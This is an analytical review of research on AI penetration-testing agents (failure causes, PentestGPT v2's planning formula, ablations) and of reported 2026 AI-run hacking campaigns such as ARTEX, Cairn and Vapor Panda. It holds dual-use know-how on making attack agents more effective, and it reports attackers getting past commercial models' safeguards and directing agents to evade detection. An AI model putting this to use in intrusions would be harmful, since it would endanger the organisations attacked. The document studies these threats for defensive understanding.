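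Models have improved a great deal since Sonnet 4.5. Mythos Preview has completed both of the AISI ranges that CyberScoop describes as small and undefended, and the OpenAI models that beat Zero Energy built and repaired their own tools during the attack. Once a model can build its own tools, a better model also builds better tools, so M and T are no longer independent. The same may be true of whole toolkits. Current coding agents could probably write much of Incalmo, which is about 8,000 lines of Python, although people would still need to know which actions to ask for.

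Specialised tools may remain useful when an attacker gets only one chance, because a conventional program repeats the same procedure correctly every time. Incalmo with Sonnet 4 succeeded in all five attempts in 28 networks, whereas Sonnet 4.5 with a command line succeeded in only two of five on the Equifax range. Specialised tools may also help when a flaw became public after the model's training, because an up-to-date exploit library covers such flaws. The Equifax flaw was easier for Sonnet 4.5 in this respect, because it dates from 2017 and is extensively documented.

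Some jobs in a cyberattack require a program, however well the model reasons. For example, a model can't test billions of possible passwords by writing out each one. But programs for such jobs are mostly free and widely available, so access to them will rarely limit an attack.

Toolkits could matter most to attackers who have to use weaker models. But the open-weight models that Singer and colleagues tried were too weak to benefit from Incalmo. Kimi K3, which can occasionally finish The Last Ones, is probably more than capable enough to benefit. If it often fails at long attacks because it mishandles individual steps, a toolkit like Incalmo could raise its success rate considerably, at least on networks with known flaws and no defenders.

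## What stops agents in the attacks they fail to finish?

A failed run leaves a log of everything the agent tried, so researchers can look for where it went wrong, but they can't always determine the cause. An agent that runs out of tokens while guessing a password may have lacked a better tool, forgotten a password it had already found, or picked a login it should have left alone.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, sorted 200 failed runs by cause, then built an agent, PentestGPT v2, to fix those problems. They concluded that better tools fix most failures on short tasks, but that long attacks fail because agents plan badly and lose track of what they know, largely regardless of the model. Other studies also find planning failures in long attacks, but the evidence is weaker that these failures are largely independent of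 the model.

### Tooling failures and planning failures

Deng and colleagues tested five published hacking agents with four models on three sets of targets. These were the 104 short web exercises in XBOW, 13 separate machines, and GOAD, a simulated company network of five hosts running Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Two researchers read 40 failed runs from each agent, independently labelled what had gone wrong, and settled disagreements by discussion.

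| Type of failure | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Missing tool or wrong syntax | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Forgot earlier findings | 18% |
| Committed to one path too early | 16% |
| Explored too much or too little before attacking | 12% |
| Completed single steps but could not link them | 12% |

The first two rows, 42% of the total, are tooling failures (the paper's "Type A"), in which the agent described the right attack but could not carry it out. The other 58% are planning failures ("Type B"), in which the agent had used its tools successfully but pursued the wrong approach or lost information it needed.

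The balance between tooling and planning failures depended on the length of the attack. On XBOW, where most tasks take one to three steps, 68% of failures were tooling failures. On GOAD, where an attack takes five to ten steps, 79% were planning failures. The overall figure of 58% planning failures depends on how many runs came from each set, so it is less informative than the difference between short and long attacks. XBOW's web exercises make up 85% of the 122 exercises, machines and hosts. A sample in that proportion would have contained at least 58% tooling failures, so the actual sample must have included a far larger share of the harder targets.

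The labels also seem to overstate how much agents would gain from better tools. Deng and colleagues gave one agent the tool documentation it lacked, and its success on XBOW rose from 27% to 38%. If 68% of its failures had needed only better tooling, fixing all of them would have raised its success to about 77%. Documentation is only part of tooling, but the more complete set of tools in PentestGPT v2 also helped less than the labels imply. Many of these runs would probably have failed later for another reason, which the logs can't show because the agent never got that far.

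Neither category obviously covers an agent that doesn't understand its target. Bouchari and colleagues found that this was the most common problem in their 30 web exercises. Their best system identified the flaw in 23 and exploited 19 of those. It failed to recognise the flaw in the other seven, where better syntax or memory would not have helped.

Failures at *reverse engineering*, working out what a compiled program does, follow a similar pattern. *Reveree* (2026) examines 852 failed runs. Except in one set of exercises, picoCTF, the agents generally recovered the program's overall structure but could not work out the details. Half of the runs ended because the agent exhausted its budget and a quarter because it gave up. These figures do not necessarily mean that agents mainly need longer runs, because the way a run ended partly reflected the agent's habits. OpenAI's Codex gave up in 98%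 of its failures, while Claude Opus exhausted its budget in 85%.

### Old scaffolds with new models

Like Anthropic's engineers, Deng and colleagues argue that scaffolds become outdated as models improve. Some scaffolds summarise heavily because early models had small context windows. Others divide the work among several agents because early models were bad at following complicated instructions. If they are right, the choice of scaffold should matter less with a better model.

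On XBOW, the five agents solved 27–39% of tasks with GPT-4o and 40–49% with GPT-5. The gap between the best and worst agents shrank from 12 percentage points to nine. As a share of the lowest score, the gap halved from 44% to 22.5%, but much of that drop came from the overall rise in scores.

The results on the other targets provide less support. Deng and colleagues report that the gap on the 13 machines narrowed from two machines to one, but that comparison excludes Cochise, an agent designed for Active Directory. Cochise took over four machines with either model, and including it widens the gap from two machines to four. On GOAD, the gap stayed at one host. In a later experiment with GPT-5.2, the other four agents were still nine points apart on XBOW, and 11 points apart when the model used extended reasoning.

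There is better evidence that the older scaffolds had lost much of their value. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.2 solved 54% of the XBOW tasks using only a command line and simple instructions. Two of the four purpose-built agents did worse with the same model, at 50% and 53%, and the best of the four reached 61%. PentestGPT v2 reached 85%. So a scaffold could still help a great deal, but only if it addressed something the model still did badly.

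### Deciding when to give up

Experienced human testers notice when an approach isn't working, and Deng and colleagues trace the planning failures to agents' inability to do the same. An agent that can't tell whether a path needs three more steps or 30 may stay on it too long, or keep exploring because it doesn't know when it has enough evidence to attack.

PentestGPT v2 therefore calculates a difficulty score, D, for each path it might take:

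D = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

The four terms, each between 0 and 1, are:

- H, the estimated number of steps left, relative to the other open paths
- E, the strength of the evidence so far, from 0.3 for a guess to 1.0 for something the agent has verified, such as a working password
- C, the share of the context window already in use
- S, the agent's success rate on this path

The model estimates how many steps are left. In a pilot study, its estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average, but it ranked paths from shorter to longer reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.71, so H compares paths instead of using the raw estimates.

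If D is above 0.6, the agent gathers more information. If D is below 0.3, it attacks. Between 0.3 and 0.6, the model decides. If D stays above 0.8 after three attempts, the agent abandons the path, though it can return if it later finds a password that might help.

Suppose an agent has failed three times on a path of medium length (H = 0.5), with plausible but unconfirmed evidence (E = 0.5) and a fifth of its context window used (C = 0.2). Its success rate, smoothed by the usual formula so that a few failures don't push it to zero, is S = 0.2. D is then 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.50, and the model decides what to do. If the agent then finds strong evidence and a short route (H = 0.1, E = 0.9, C = 0.3, S = 0.6), D falls to 0.20 and the agent attacks.

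Taken literally, the formula makes it hard to abandon a path. After three failures on the longest open path, with only guesses as evidence, the terms other than C add up to 0.67, so D can't pass 0.8 until the context window is about 65% full. PentestGPT v2 abandoned 4.2 paths per machine on average, so either its context window often filled up or the software scales these terms differently from the published formula.

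PentestGPT v2 changed direction much more readily than the original PentestGPT. It followed a path for an average of 5.1 steps before switching, compared with 12.4 for the original, and explored 7.8 paths per machine instead of 3.2. On one difficult machine, the original agent obtained scrambled passwords and made 47 failed attempts to crack them. PentestGPT v2 stopped after repeated failures and found another way past the login.

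The same caution made PentestGPT v2 fail on another machine, which used a custom protocol with no public documentation. The agent dropped the correct line of attack after three failures. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't distinguish a hopeless path from one that needs a new idea, because both produce repeated failures and poor estimates of the work left.

It is also unclear how much the score itself helps. On the 30 runs used to tune the system, the agent completed 73.8% of subtasks when it penalised difficult paths in choosing its next step, and 68.4% when it did not. Even that small gain may overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the size of the penalty using the same runs.

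### Tools, planning and memory, added in turn

To measure what each part of PentestGPT v2 contributed, Deng and colleagues started with GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning and a command line. They first added interfaces and documentation for 38 security tools, then the planner, which keeps a tree of possible attacks and uses the difficulty score. Finally, they added memory, a database of hosts, services, passwords, open sessions and weaknesses. The scaffold gives the model only the information from this database that is relevant to its current path.

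| Components | XBOW tasks solved | Machines taken over (of 13) | GOAD hosts taken over (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With tools and planner | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With tools, planner and memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Tools helped most on the short web tasks and not at all on the five-host network, where planning and memory each added one compromised host. This matches the pattern in the failed runs. With the same model, a better scaffold raised the XBOW score by 31 percentage points and doubled the number of hosts compromised.

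The GOAD network has only five hosts, so each one changes the result in that column by 20 percentage points. Deng and colleagues say they report the best of three trials for hosts and machines, but elsewhere they describe the same results as averages. The complete system took over the same four hosts in all three trials, so its result looks stable. They don't give this detail for the intermediate versions, so one lucky trial could account for the third host.

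Each component's contribution also depends on the order in which the researchers added them, and the experiment covers only four of the eight possible combinations of the three components. Tools gained nothing on GOAD when added first, but they might have gained a host if the agent could already remember its passwords. Tools can matter on multi-host networks, where Singer and colleagues' Incalmo toolkit made a very large difference. The effects of the planner and memory are also hard to separate, because the planner stores its attack tree outside the context window, which is already a form of persistent memory.

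Extended reasoning is the closest the study comes to improving the model while leaving everything else unchanged. On XBOW, it added 6–10 percentage points in 14 of 15 agent-model pairings. The exception was PentestGPT v2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which gained three points. On GOAD, extended reasoning allowed PentestGPT v2 to take a fourth host with two of the three models. The agent identified the right attack for the fifth host but ran out of tokens before taking it, so the length of the run had become the constraint.

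Some of the practice machines have published solutions that the models may have seen in training. In 2025, PentestGPT v2 entered a live competition on the training site Hack The Box before solutions to the machines were public. It compromised 10 of the 13 machines, made up of all eight rated easy or medium and two of the three rated hard. It failed on both machines in the top category. Its planning evidently worked on unfamiliar machines, but the competition included no comparison with a simpler scaffold.

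### Remembering the evidence without using it

If forgetting stops agents in long attacks, better memory should help. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, tested this in two later set-ups. In the first, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 ran in the original PentestGPT, and a person typed the commands it proposed. In the second, Claude Opus 4.8 ran in a newer, autonomous version. The researchers gave each version notes on the parts of the target it had already examined.

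The notes didn't improve success in either set-up. Opus 4.8 solved all three practice machines in every valid run, with or without them. The researchers tested Kimi K2.5's notes only on the easiest machine, which it solved every time. The notes didn't reduce the number of steps it took, and they nearly tripled its reasoning time, from 99 to 287 seconds per cycle.

This is weak evidence against the importance of memory, because the autonomous agent never repeated an identical piece of exploration and had forgotten nothing that the notes could restore. Its scaffold already kept a full database and showed the model a selection from it at each step. By contrast, the simplest version in Deng and colleagues' experiment dropped older text as the run went on. Adding reliable memory may help an agent a lot if it has none, but very little if it already has some.

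In its three failed runs, Kimi K2.5 had useful evidence but never turned it into a workable attack. It stalled once on the second machine and twice on the third, after completing between seven and nine of 14 subtasks. In one run, it found a file whose name was the password it needed, but it mistook the file's misleading contents for the password and spent about ten cycles guessing logins. In another, it forgot earlier work and repeated it, but the run finally failed because the agent misread a web address as a location in a program's memory.

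Lovelace and colleagues also tested the newer Claude Opus 5 on a longer exercise, Enigma, without the added notes. It made 60 decisions in each of three runs and never got into the machine. Each run included 24–26 tasks to map the target in detail and 27–32 to test possible weaknesses. Two runs included no exploit attempts, and the third included four, all unsuccessful. Again, the agent never repeated a task exactly, but it kept splitting its investigation of the same two services into smaller questions.

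Deng and colleagues would count this as too much exploration before attacking, one of the problems their difficulty score should reduce. But the scaffold may have caused it rather than the model. The scaffold made Opus 5 choose one small task at a time, and the scaffold's developers had seen the same behaviour in their own test. Three runs in one scaffold aren't enough to tell whether Opus 5 would have done better in a plain loop.

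Bouchari and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a simpler agent. In one failed run of 50 steps, the agent found a way around a website's filter at step 31 but never used it. It spent most of the remaining steps searching the site's image files for the hidden string.

### When an expert supplies the plan

Giving the agent a ready-made plan tests more directly whether planning is the problem. Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) did this in *Autonomous Adversary*, using a simulated company network at the National Research Council of Canada. The agent started with access to one machine. A model planned each step, a program carried it out, and a second copy of the model judged from the output whether the step had worked.

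In the first of two scenarios, the agents had to obtain an administrator's credentials, reach a protected file and clean up. An expert had divided this into nine tasks. The second had ten tasks and required moving through more machines. The agents worked in three modes: with the expert's plan and tests for success, with a plan they wrote themselves, or with full autonomy, where they also had to explore the network first.

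| Best run, tasks completed | Expert's plan | Own plan | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1: Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Scenario 1: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Scenario 1: GPT-5.1 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 13 | 2 of 10 |
| Scenario 1: Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 11 |
| Scenario 2: Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Scenario 2: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
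| Scenario 2: GPT-5.1 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 15 | 3 of 16 |
| Scenario 2: Gemini 3 Pro | 4 of 10 | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

With the expert's plan, three models completed the first scenario in 17–33 minutes. They could evidently carry out each step, so their trouble in the other modes came at least partly from choosing and ordering the steps. In the second scenario, no model got past six of the ten tasks even with the plan, so planning can't have been the only obstacle there.

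The percentages are not comparable across modes, because the agents wrote their own task lists in two of them. In the first scenario, Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of its 20 tasks under full autonomy but didn't reach the protected file. Opus 4.5 completed 19 of 20 with its own plan. It failed to obtain the administrator's credentials, a step that was essential in the expert's plan, but found another route and read the file. All the figures come from the best of several runs, so they show what each model could do rather than what it usually did.

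Agents repeated themselves a lot in some of the weaker performances. Under full autonomy, Sonnet 4.5 tried 15 times to collect one set of credentials and failed, using about 260,000 tokens. With the expert's plan, it needed only 129,000 tokens for the entire nine-task attack. Mamun and colleagues describe other loops in which each attempt differed only superficially from the last. Such retries add little to the chance of success, unlike the independent retries in the 32-step example.

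### Mistaking weak evidence for success

The agents also went ahead when they should have stopped. In another run, Sonnet 4.5 spent 29 minutes and 133,000 tokens failing to find an administrator's credentials. The judging model correctly marked the task as failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded. It tried an older password on a new machine, and the run ended when that failed.

Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, looked for such problems across the system's runs. They selected the run with the most verified progress for each combination of model, scenario and mode. Five other AI models then read each complete log and named the main thing that had held the agent back. Twenty-nine runs received all five judgments.

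| Scenario and mode | Most common diagnosis | Saw no useful change of approach | Saw an unsupported assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, expert's plan | Execution | 25% | 17% |
| 1, own plan | Planning | 75% | 83% |
| 1, full autonomy | Mostly planning | 100% | 60% |
| 2, expert's plan | Planning or recovery | 100% | 72% |
| 2, own plan | Execution | 100% | 60% |
| 2, full autonomy | Planning | 80% | 87% |

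The last two columns give shares of the individual judgments. The diagnoses and the third column cover the four models with the most complete results, while the last column covers all models tested.

In the first scenario, the diagnosed problem was execution when the agents had the expert's plan and planning when they didn't, as one would expect. The second scenario did not show this pattern. With their own plans, the agents mostly failed to carry out steps correctly, for example by issuing commands with missing values or assuming a program was working because it had started. With the expert's plan, they relied on credentials and permissions they had not checked, and failed to adjust when these didn't work.

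Across all 29 runs, 61% of judgments mentioned an unsupported assumption. A typical assumption was that credentials for one part of the network would also work in another. An agent could then try tool after tool without questioning the assumption that made them all fail.

The judging step often made matters worse. In 86% of judgments, the model that checked the agent's work or another part of the scaffold contributed to the problem, for instance by accepting the creation of a file as proof that an attack had worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 separately rated how cautious the checker's explanations were on a scale from 0 to 1, giving explanations of failure 0.92 and explanations of success 0.70. This suggests that the checker accepted signs of success too readily, but the ratings don't measure how often its verdicts were wrong. For the runs that used an expert's plan, Mamun and colleagues reviewed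 every verdict and found that the verdicts matched the intended criteria. Those criteria may have been clearer than the ones the agents wrote for themselves.

A checker that uses the same model as the agent may have the same misunderstandings. If so, it would add little to the agent's own judgment, no matter how many times it ran.

These diagnoses are tentative. Lohrasbi and colleagues chose the most successful runs, so their figures can't show how common each problem is. Three of the runs with an expert's plan completed every task in the first scenario, yet the judges still had to name a main obstacle. In 11 of the 23 runs from the four main models, no more than three of the five judges agreed on the main obstacle. The biggest weakness is that the researchers did not correct any of the suspected causes and run the agent again, so it is unclear whether replacing an over-optimistic checker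 would have turned many failures into successes or only revealed them sooner.

### Do better models remove planning failures?

Deng and colleagues' results cast doubt on their claim that difficulty-aware planning provides something that improvements in models can't. On GOAD, the target where they found the most planning failures, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 let each of the five older agents compromise one more host without any change to its scaffold. That is as much as the planner or the memory added in their experiment with GPT-5.2.

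Mythos Preview is a more serious counterexample. About two months after the paper appeared, it finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack. Opus 4.6 never finished it with the same token budget. An agent can't complete an attack of that length if it always forgets its findings or stays on the wrong path. AISI's report doesn't mention a difficulty score or attack tree, although it doesn't describe the scaffold in detail. Mythos Preview most likely succeeded because it planned better than Opus 4.6, recovered better or had the technical skill to avoid getting stuck.

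These results disprove only the strong version of the claim. They show that a better model can get through a long attack without a planner like PentestGPT v2's, but not that such a planner would be useless. Even the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed in four of its ten runs, and a planner might have rescued some of them. No one has published a comparison of Mythos Preview with and without one. Steps on the two networks may also differ in size, so 32 steps on one are not necessarily more than three times as hard as ten on the other.

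The failures on Enigma suggest the opposite, since Opus 5 is newer than Mythos Preview and still never moved from exploring to a successful attack. But it had only 60 decisions per run and worked in a scaffold that may have encouraged the problem, while Mythos Preview had up to 100 million tokens. Running both models on both targets, in a plain loop and with a planner, would show whether the difference lies in the model, the scaffold or the target. It would also show whether planners are losing their advantage, as the older scaffolds had by GPT-5.2, when they were hardly better than a command line.

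## What did people still do in the AI-run campaigns of 2026?

GTG-1002's operators chose about 30 targets, approved the important steps and ran the attacks on a scaffold that people had worked hard to build. By the autumn of 2026, anyone could download such a scaffold, and some attackers used one against hundreds of targets at once. In one of the most automated campaigns, the operator wrote a few lines of instructions and apparently left the rest to the agents. In other campaigns, people still broke in themselves, supplied old keys or told the agents what to do next.

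### Google's findings from May to November

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, described attackers as moving from early experiments with generative models to using them on an industrial scale. The group (GTIG) tracks hackers and draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company.

In September, GTIG said it had "not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines against targets in the wild", according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*. The same report described an attacker who compromised an organisation's cloud systems, then used a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials from other organisations in under six hours. The agents managed the scans and fixed errors themselves.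 According to CyberInsider, GTIG thought the campaign's speed and independence mattered more than its techniques, which were not new.

GTIG's next report, on 16 November, described exploit_agent, a framework it had found on an exposed server. The report said attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time". Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* explains that the framework compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, looked for the flaw the update had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it. Such an attack works only on sites that haven't installed the update.

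Exploit_agent therefore covered the work between the release of a patch and an attempted break-in. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* notes that GTIG found separate scripts on the server for later stages, such as exploring internal networks and collecting more passwords. Someone also had to set up the system. Clubic's *Google a repéré des pirates* reports that a comment in the configuration file told the operator to enter the models' access keys by hand. Another comment called the system a pilot. Data from victims suggested the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, but GTIG did not say whether a person had picked individual sites.

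The discovery shows that an attacker had automated these stages, but nobody outside the operation knows how often they succeeded. The server held stolen data, but GTIG did not establish that the attacker had stolen it with an exploit written by the framework, or say how many victims there were, as NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out.

The September and November findings are compatible because the first was about complete attacks and the second was about part of one. In between, after CrowdStrike published a report on another campaign on 29 October, GTIG's Rohit Nambiar said there was no evidence yet of hacking with no human in the loop, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. But Lizzie Clark describes JadePuffer, a ransomware operation disclosed in July, as using an agent to automate an entire intrusion,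 from reconnaissance to encrypting the victim's files. Which attack was the "first" autonomous one depends on how much human involvement a researcher allows and which attacks they have seen.

GTIG places the current threat at the fifth of seven stages. *Un seuil important a été dépassé*, in Journal de l'Économie, reports that GTIG expects simple attacks to run with almost no human involvement within one to three months and sophisticated attacks to become fully autonomous within three to six months. The second forecast can be tested by mid-May 2027.

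### A hundred companies and a few lines of instructions

Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen installations of Cairn that people were using maliciously. Cairn is free software for solving problems with several agents, which share their results on a common board. The installations' control panels were open to the internet, so Fagerland could watch the attacks as they happened. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a syndicated Reuters story, describes the most prolific operator.

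From 25 September 2026, this person used agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The instructions outlined the preferred attack methods in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. By mid-October, the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and had reportedly broken into those of more than 100 companies, a success rate of about 8%. Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used $5,000 worth of tokens, or $50 per break-in.

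A successful break-in typically took 23 hours. The campaign had run for about three weeks, or 500 hours, so on average four or five of the 100 successful break-ins were under way at a time. If failed attempts took as long, the average was about 55 attempts at a time.

People could hardly have supervised this campaign as closely as GTG-1002's operators supervised theirs. At the earlier estimate of eight minutes to two hours per target, 1,200 sites would have required 160 to 2,400 hours of approvals. Fagerland told Reuters that he had assumed hacking agents would need at least some supervision, but that the technology had clearly moved past that.

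The operator at least chose the countries and the type of business. It is less clear who chose the individual sites. According to *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), a Russian news report, the agents selected the shops, while Reuters says only that the hacker set them loose on shops in those countries.

The agents' task also covered only the early steps of a theft. They had to run code on the shop's server and try to install a web shell, a small program for controlling the server remotely. NorForge thought the operator wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems for later use. Reuters could not determine how much data, if any, had left the compromised sites. The campaign is therefore good evidence that agents can get into many websites unsupervised, but it provides little evidence about whether they can move from one compromised system to others or steal data.

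The figure of more than 100 companies is also hard to verify. Deere, the farm-equipment maker, said it had dealt with an incident and found no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja said the attack had reached a separate site that held only product-support information. Cummins was still investigating a site run by a supplier, and two smaller businesses acknowledged break-ins. The other companies Reuters contacted did not reply, so the evidence for most of the sites is Cairn's own records. Agents in laboratory tests often mistook weak evidence for success, but that mistake should be less common here because a program can easily test whether its code has run on a server.

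Fagerland's scan of the exposed control panels could confirm only 11% of the stolen passwords, keys and other secrets it found as valid. Some of the rest may have worked earlier, or may have been of a type the scanner couldn't test.

### ARTEX and its operators

ARTEX has drawn the most official attention of the free frameworks. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026, ten months after Anthropic detected GTG-1002. It provides a command shell, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents. These supply the loop, memory and tools described earlier, and the attacker connects a model. Shivam writes in *ARTEX explained* that an operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective in ordinary language, then follows its progress on a dashboard and can intervene.

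In an alert on 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August, and that some had gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, the FBI also said that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. The developer withdrew the original in October because of the abuse, but copies and a commercial version remain in circulation.

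One of the best-documented users of ARTEX, however, was an experienced espionage group, Vapor Panda. The security company CrowdStrike links the group to China and says it has attacked governments and other organisations since 2021. CrowdStrike found that it began using ARTEX on 17 October. In 11 days, the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence firms.

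In its report, CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active at nine organisations after breaking in. The company told CyberScoop that about 140 organisations had been compromised, but that number includes cases where it had only moderate confidence in the evidence, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike: Vapor Panda used ARTEX AI on 140 targets*.

Vapor Panda's operator stepped in during the attacks. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which the operator told the agents, in passages labelled "human instruction", to write web shells, extract administrators' passwords and find out which machines had security software. In one case, the operator asked for Windows machines that lacked CrowdStrike's product. These instructions covered what to look for next and how to avoid detection. Irregular's tests suggest that even strong models are poor at avoiding detection, but the transcripts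 don't show whether the agents needed this help or the operator simply wanted control.

The operator also supplied information that the agent could not have worked out by reasoning. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's account of an attack on a Greek government body. The operator gave the agent a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory, which contained keys that had probably never been changed. The agent used them to read mailboxes and found settings for the organisation's private network in one user's sent mail. It combined these settings with a key that the operator said came from a May 2024 leak, and reached the internal network.

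ARTEX probably helped most by working in parallel. CrowdStrike thought it let one operator try more techniques on more targets than would be feasible by hand, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person typing commands typically managed up to 40 an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The difference in useful work may be smaller, since 47–90% of agents' commands in the logs that Singer and colleagues examined were irrelevant to the attack. But even if 90% of ARTEX's commands were wasted, 150 useful ones an hour would remain.

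In a single intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times the token limit in AISI's tests on The Last Ones. Several agents shared that total, so it doesn't mean that one agent stayed on task for 14 times as long.

Other ARTEX users seemed to have little backing. CrowdStrike attributed thefts from South Korean banks in September and October to a single Chinese speaker working for money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports that this person ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model and gave it a written prompt on how to test its targets. The attacker got in through minor services, such as one that let brokers check the progress of loans, then asked Claude to help find Telegram groups that traded in Korean data. The person therefore still did part of the work of selling the data.

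iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists two more cases. South Korean police arrested seven people suspected of stealing about 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX. Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with China, used ARTEX in an attack through a backup service sold by the software company ConnectWise. It tried to get into more than 2,250 customers' systems, and the security company Huntress found at least 162 compromised. Some accounts of the FBI alert describe all 2,250 as accessible to the attackers, which could make the attack look about 14 times as successful as the confirmed figure.

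### Breaking in by hand

Kaspersky, another security company, described a campaign in which people and AI divided the work differently. Chinese-speaking attackers used CyberStrikeAI, a free framework similar to ARTEX, against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. They broke in "by hand" through a database server, spent about a day on reconnaissance and then did nothing for two weeks.

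They then installed a small program on the victim's machine that executed commands from a model running on their own server. The agent secured its access and examined the machine in the first two minutes, then mapped the network over the next five hours. A few days later, it moved to other machines, collected passwords and exported a database in less than an hour. It took three to four days to compromise the accounts that controlled the whole network.

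In the Cairn campaign, agents broke in, but nobody has documented much of what happened afterward. In this campaign, people broke in and the agent did most of the rest. Together, the two campaigns suggest that agents can do useful work at every stage, but they don't show that either system could have done the other's part.

### Playbooks and downloaded skills

CrowdStrike also described four groups or individuals who attacked organisations between May and August 2026. All four got past the safeguards of commercial AI models. kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер* details how they organised the work.

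The first attacker targeted at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina and stole credentials, along with the medical records of at least one victim. The attacker had built a system of two agents that ran in Claude Code. The "Supervisor" chose the next step from a prepared playbook, and the "Executor" carried it out. The system also used PentestGPT, whose successor Deng and colleagues tested.

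The prepared playbook put part of the planning into the scaffold. It may have helped as the expert's plan did in Mamun and colleagues' tests, although it can't have been tailored to each hospital's network as that plan was to the test network. CrowdStrike's account doesn't include a comparison without the playbook, so the playbook's effect is unknown.

The fourth group, which spoke Russian, went further in this direction. A single command started a seven-stage workflow in which Claude Code was largely free to choose its methods. The group stole business customers' data from an American software vendor. A second attacker, probably Chinese-speaking, built two systems. One let Claude Code work almost independently, and the other divided the work among specialised agents.

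The least skilled of the four attackers was in Indonesia. According to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026), this attacker knew only the basics of security and gave Claude Code 819 "skills", ready-made sets of instructions from public repositories. The attacker sometimes had to push the model to keep trying, but still compromised several Indonesian government domains and some private organisations. This supports the FBI's claim about minimal expertise, at least for poorly protected targets. During the attack, the attacker seems to have contributed mainly persistence, which a simple loop could also provide.

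### Who did what

| Campaign | People supplied in advance | People did during the attack | Agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft from a compromised cloud | Access to the cloud, written instructions | Little or nothing reported | Ran scans, fixed errors, collected credentials |
| Argentine healthcare | Playbook and two-agent system | Not reported | Chose steps from the playbook and executed them |
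| Indonesian government domains | 819 downloaded skills | Pushed the model to continue | Carried out the intrusions |
| African and Latin American education | Initial break-in and first reconnaissance | Set goals | Mapped networks, moved between machines, exported data |
| Vapor Panda | Targets, old keys | Gave instructions at decision points | Tried several routes at once, linked findings |
| Online shops (Cairn) | Countries, type of business, short instructions | Apparently nothing | Looked for flaws and broke in |
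| French websites (exploit_agent) | Configuration, model keys, scripts for later stages | Nothing between patch and attempted attack | Found fixed flaws, wrote and ran exploits |

People or their employers also had to arrange servers and access to a model, though this can become partly automatic. Amazon found one ARTEX operation that used stolen keys to access a model and used the model to help search for more keys.

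The reports contain the least detail about people checking the agents' results. Nobody has published a count of the agents' false claims for any campaign in the table. The Cairn operator may have tolerated false claims of success, since with 1,200 targets each one wastes only a little time later. A spy agency that wants one ministry's mail has more reason to check whether a claim is true.

GreyNoise's *AI-orchestrated campaign against PaperCut NG/MF* shows one form of checking, testing an attack once before repeating it hundreds of times, which takes much less effort than reviewing every result. An attacker wanted to exploit newly published flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. Before the campaign began on 1 September, the attacker's system had gained full administrative control at one target in Australia. The attacker then took over 440 servers in 48 countries, according to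 Clubic. The target list also excluded 28 countries, including Russia and China, which looks more like a person's political or legal caution than a technical choice.

### Is the model now the scarce part?

Klein had called the framework the hardest part of GTG-1002's system. In a 2026 analysis of misuse, Anthropic predicted that scaffolding would come to distinguish the more dangerous attackers. ARTEX and Cairn make this less likely for ordinary crime, because anyone can download them and so they give no attacker an advantage over others. A well-funded group could still build something better, and GTIG found a China-linked group working on its own framework.

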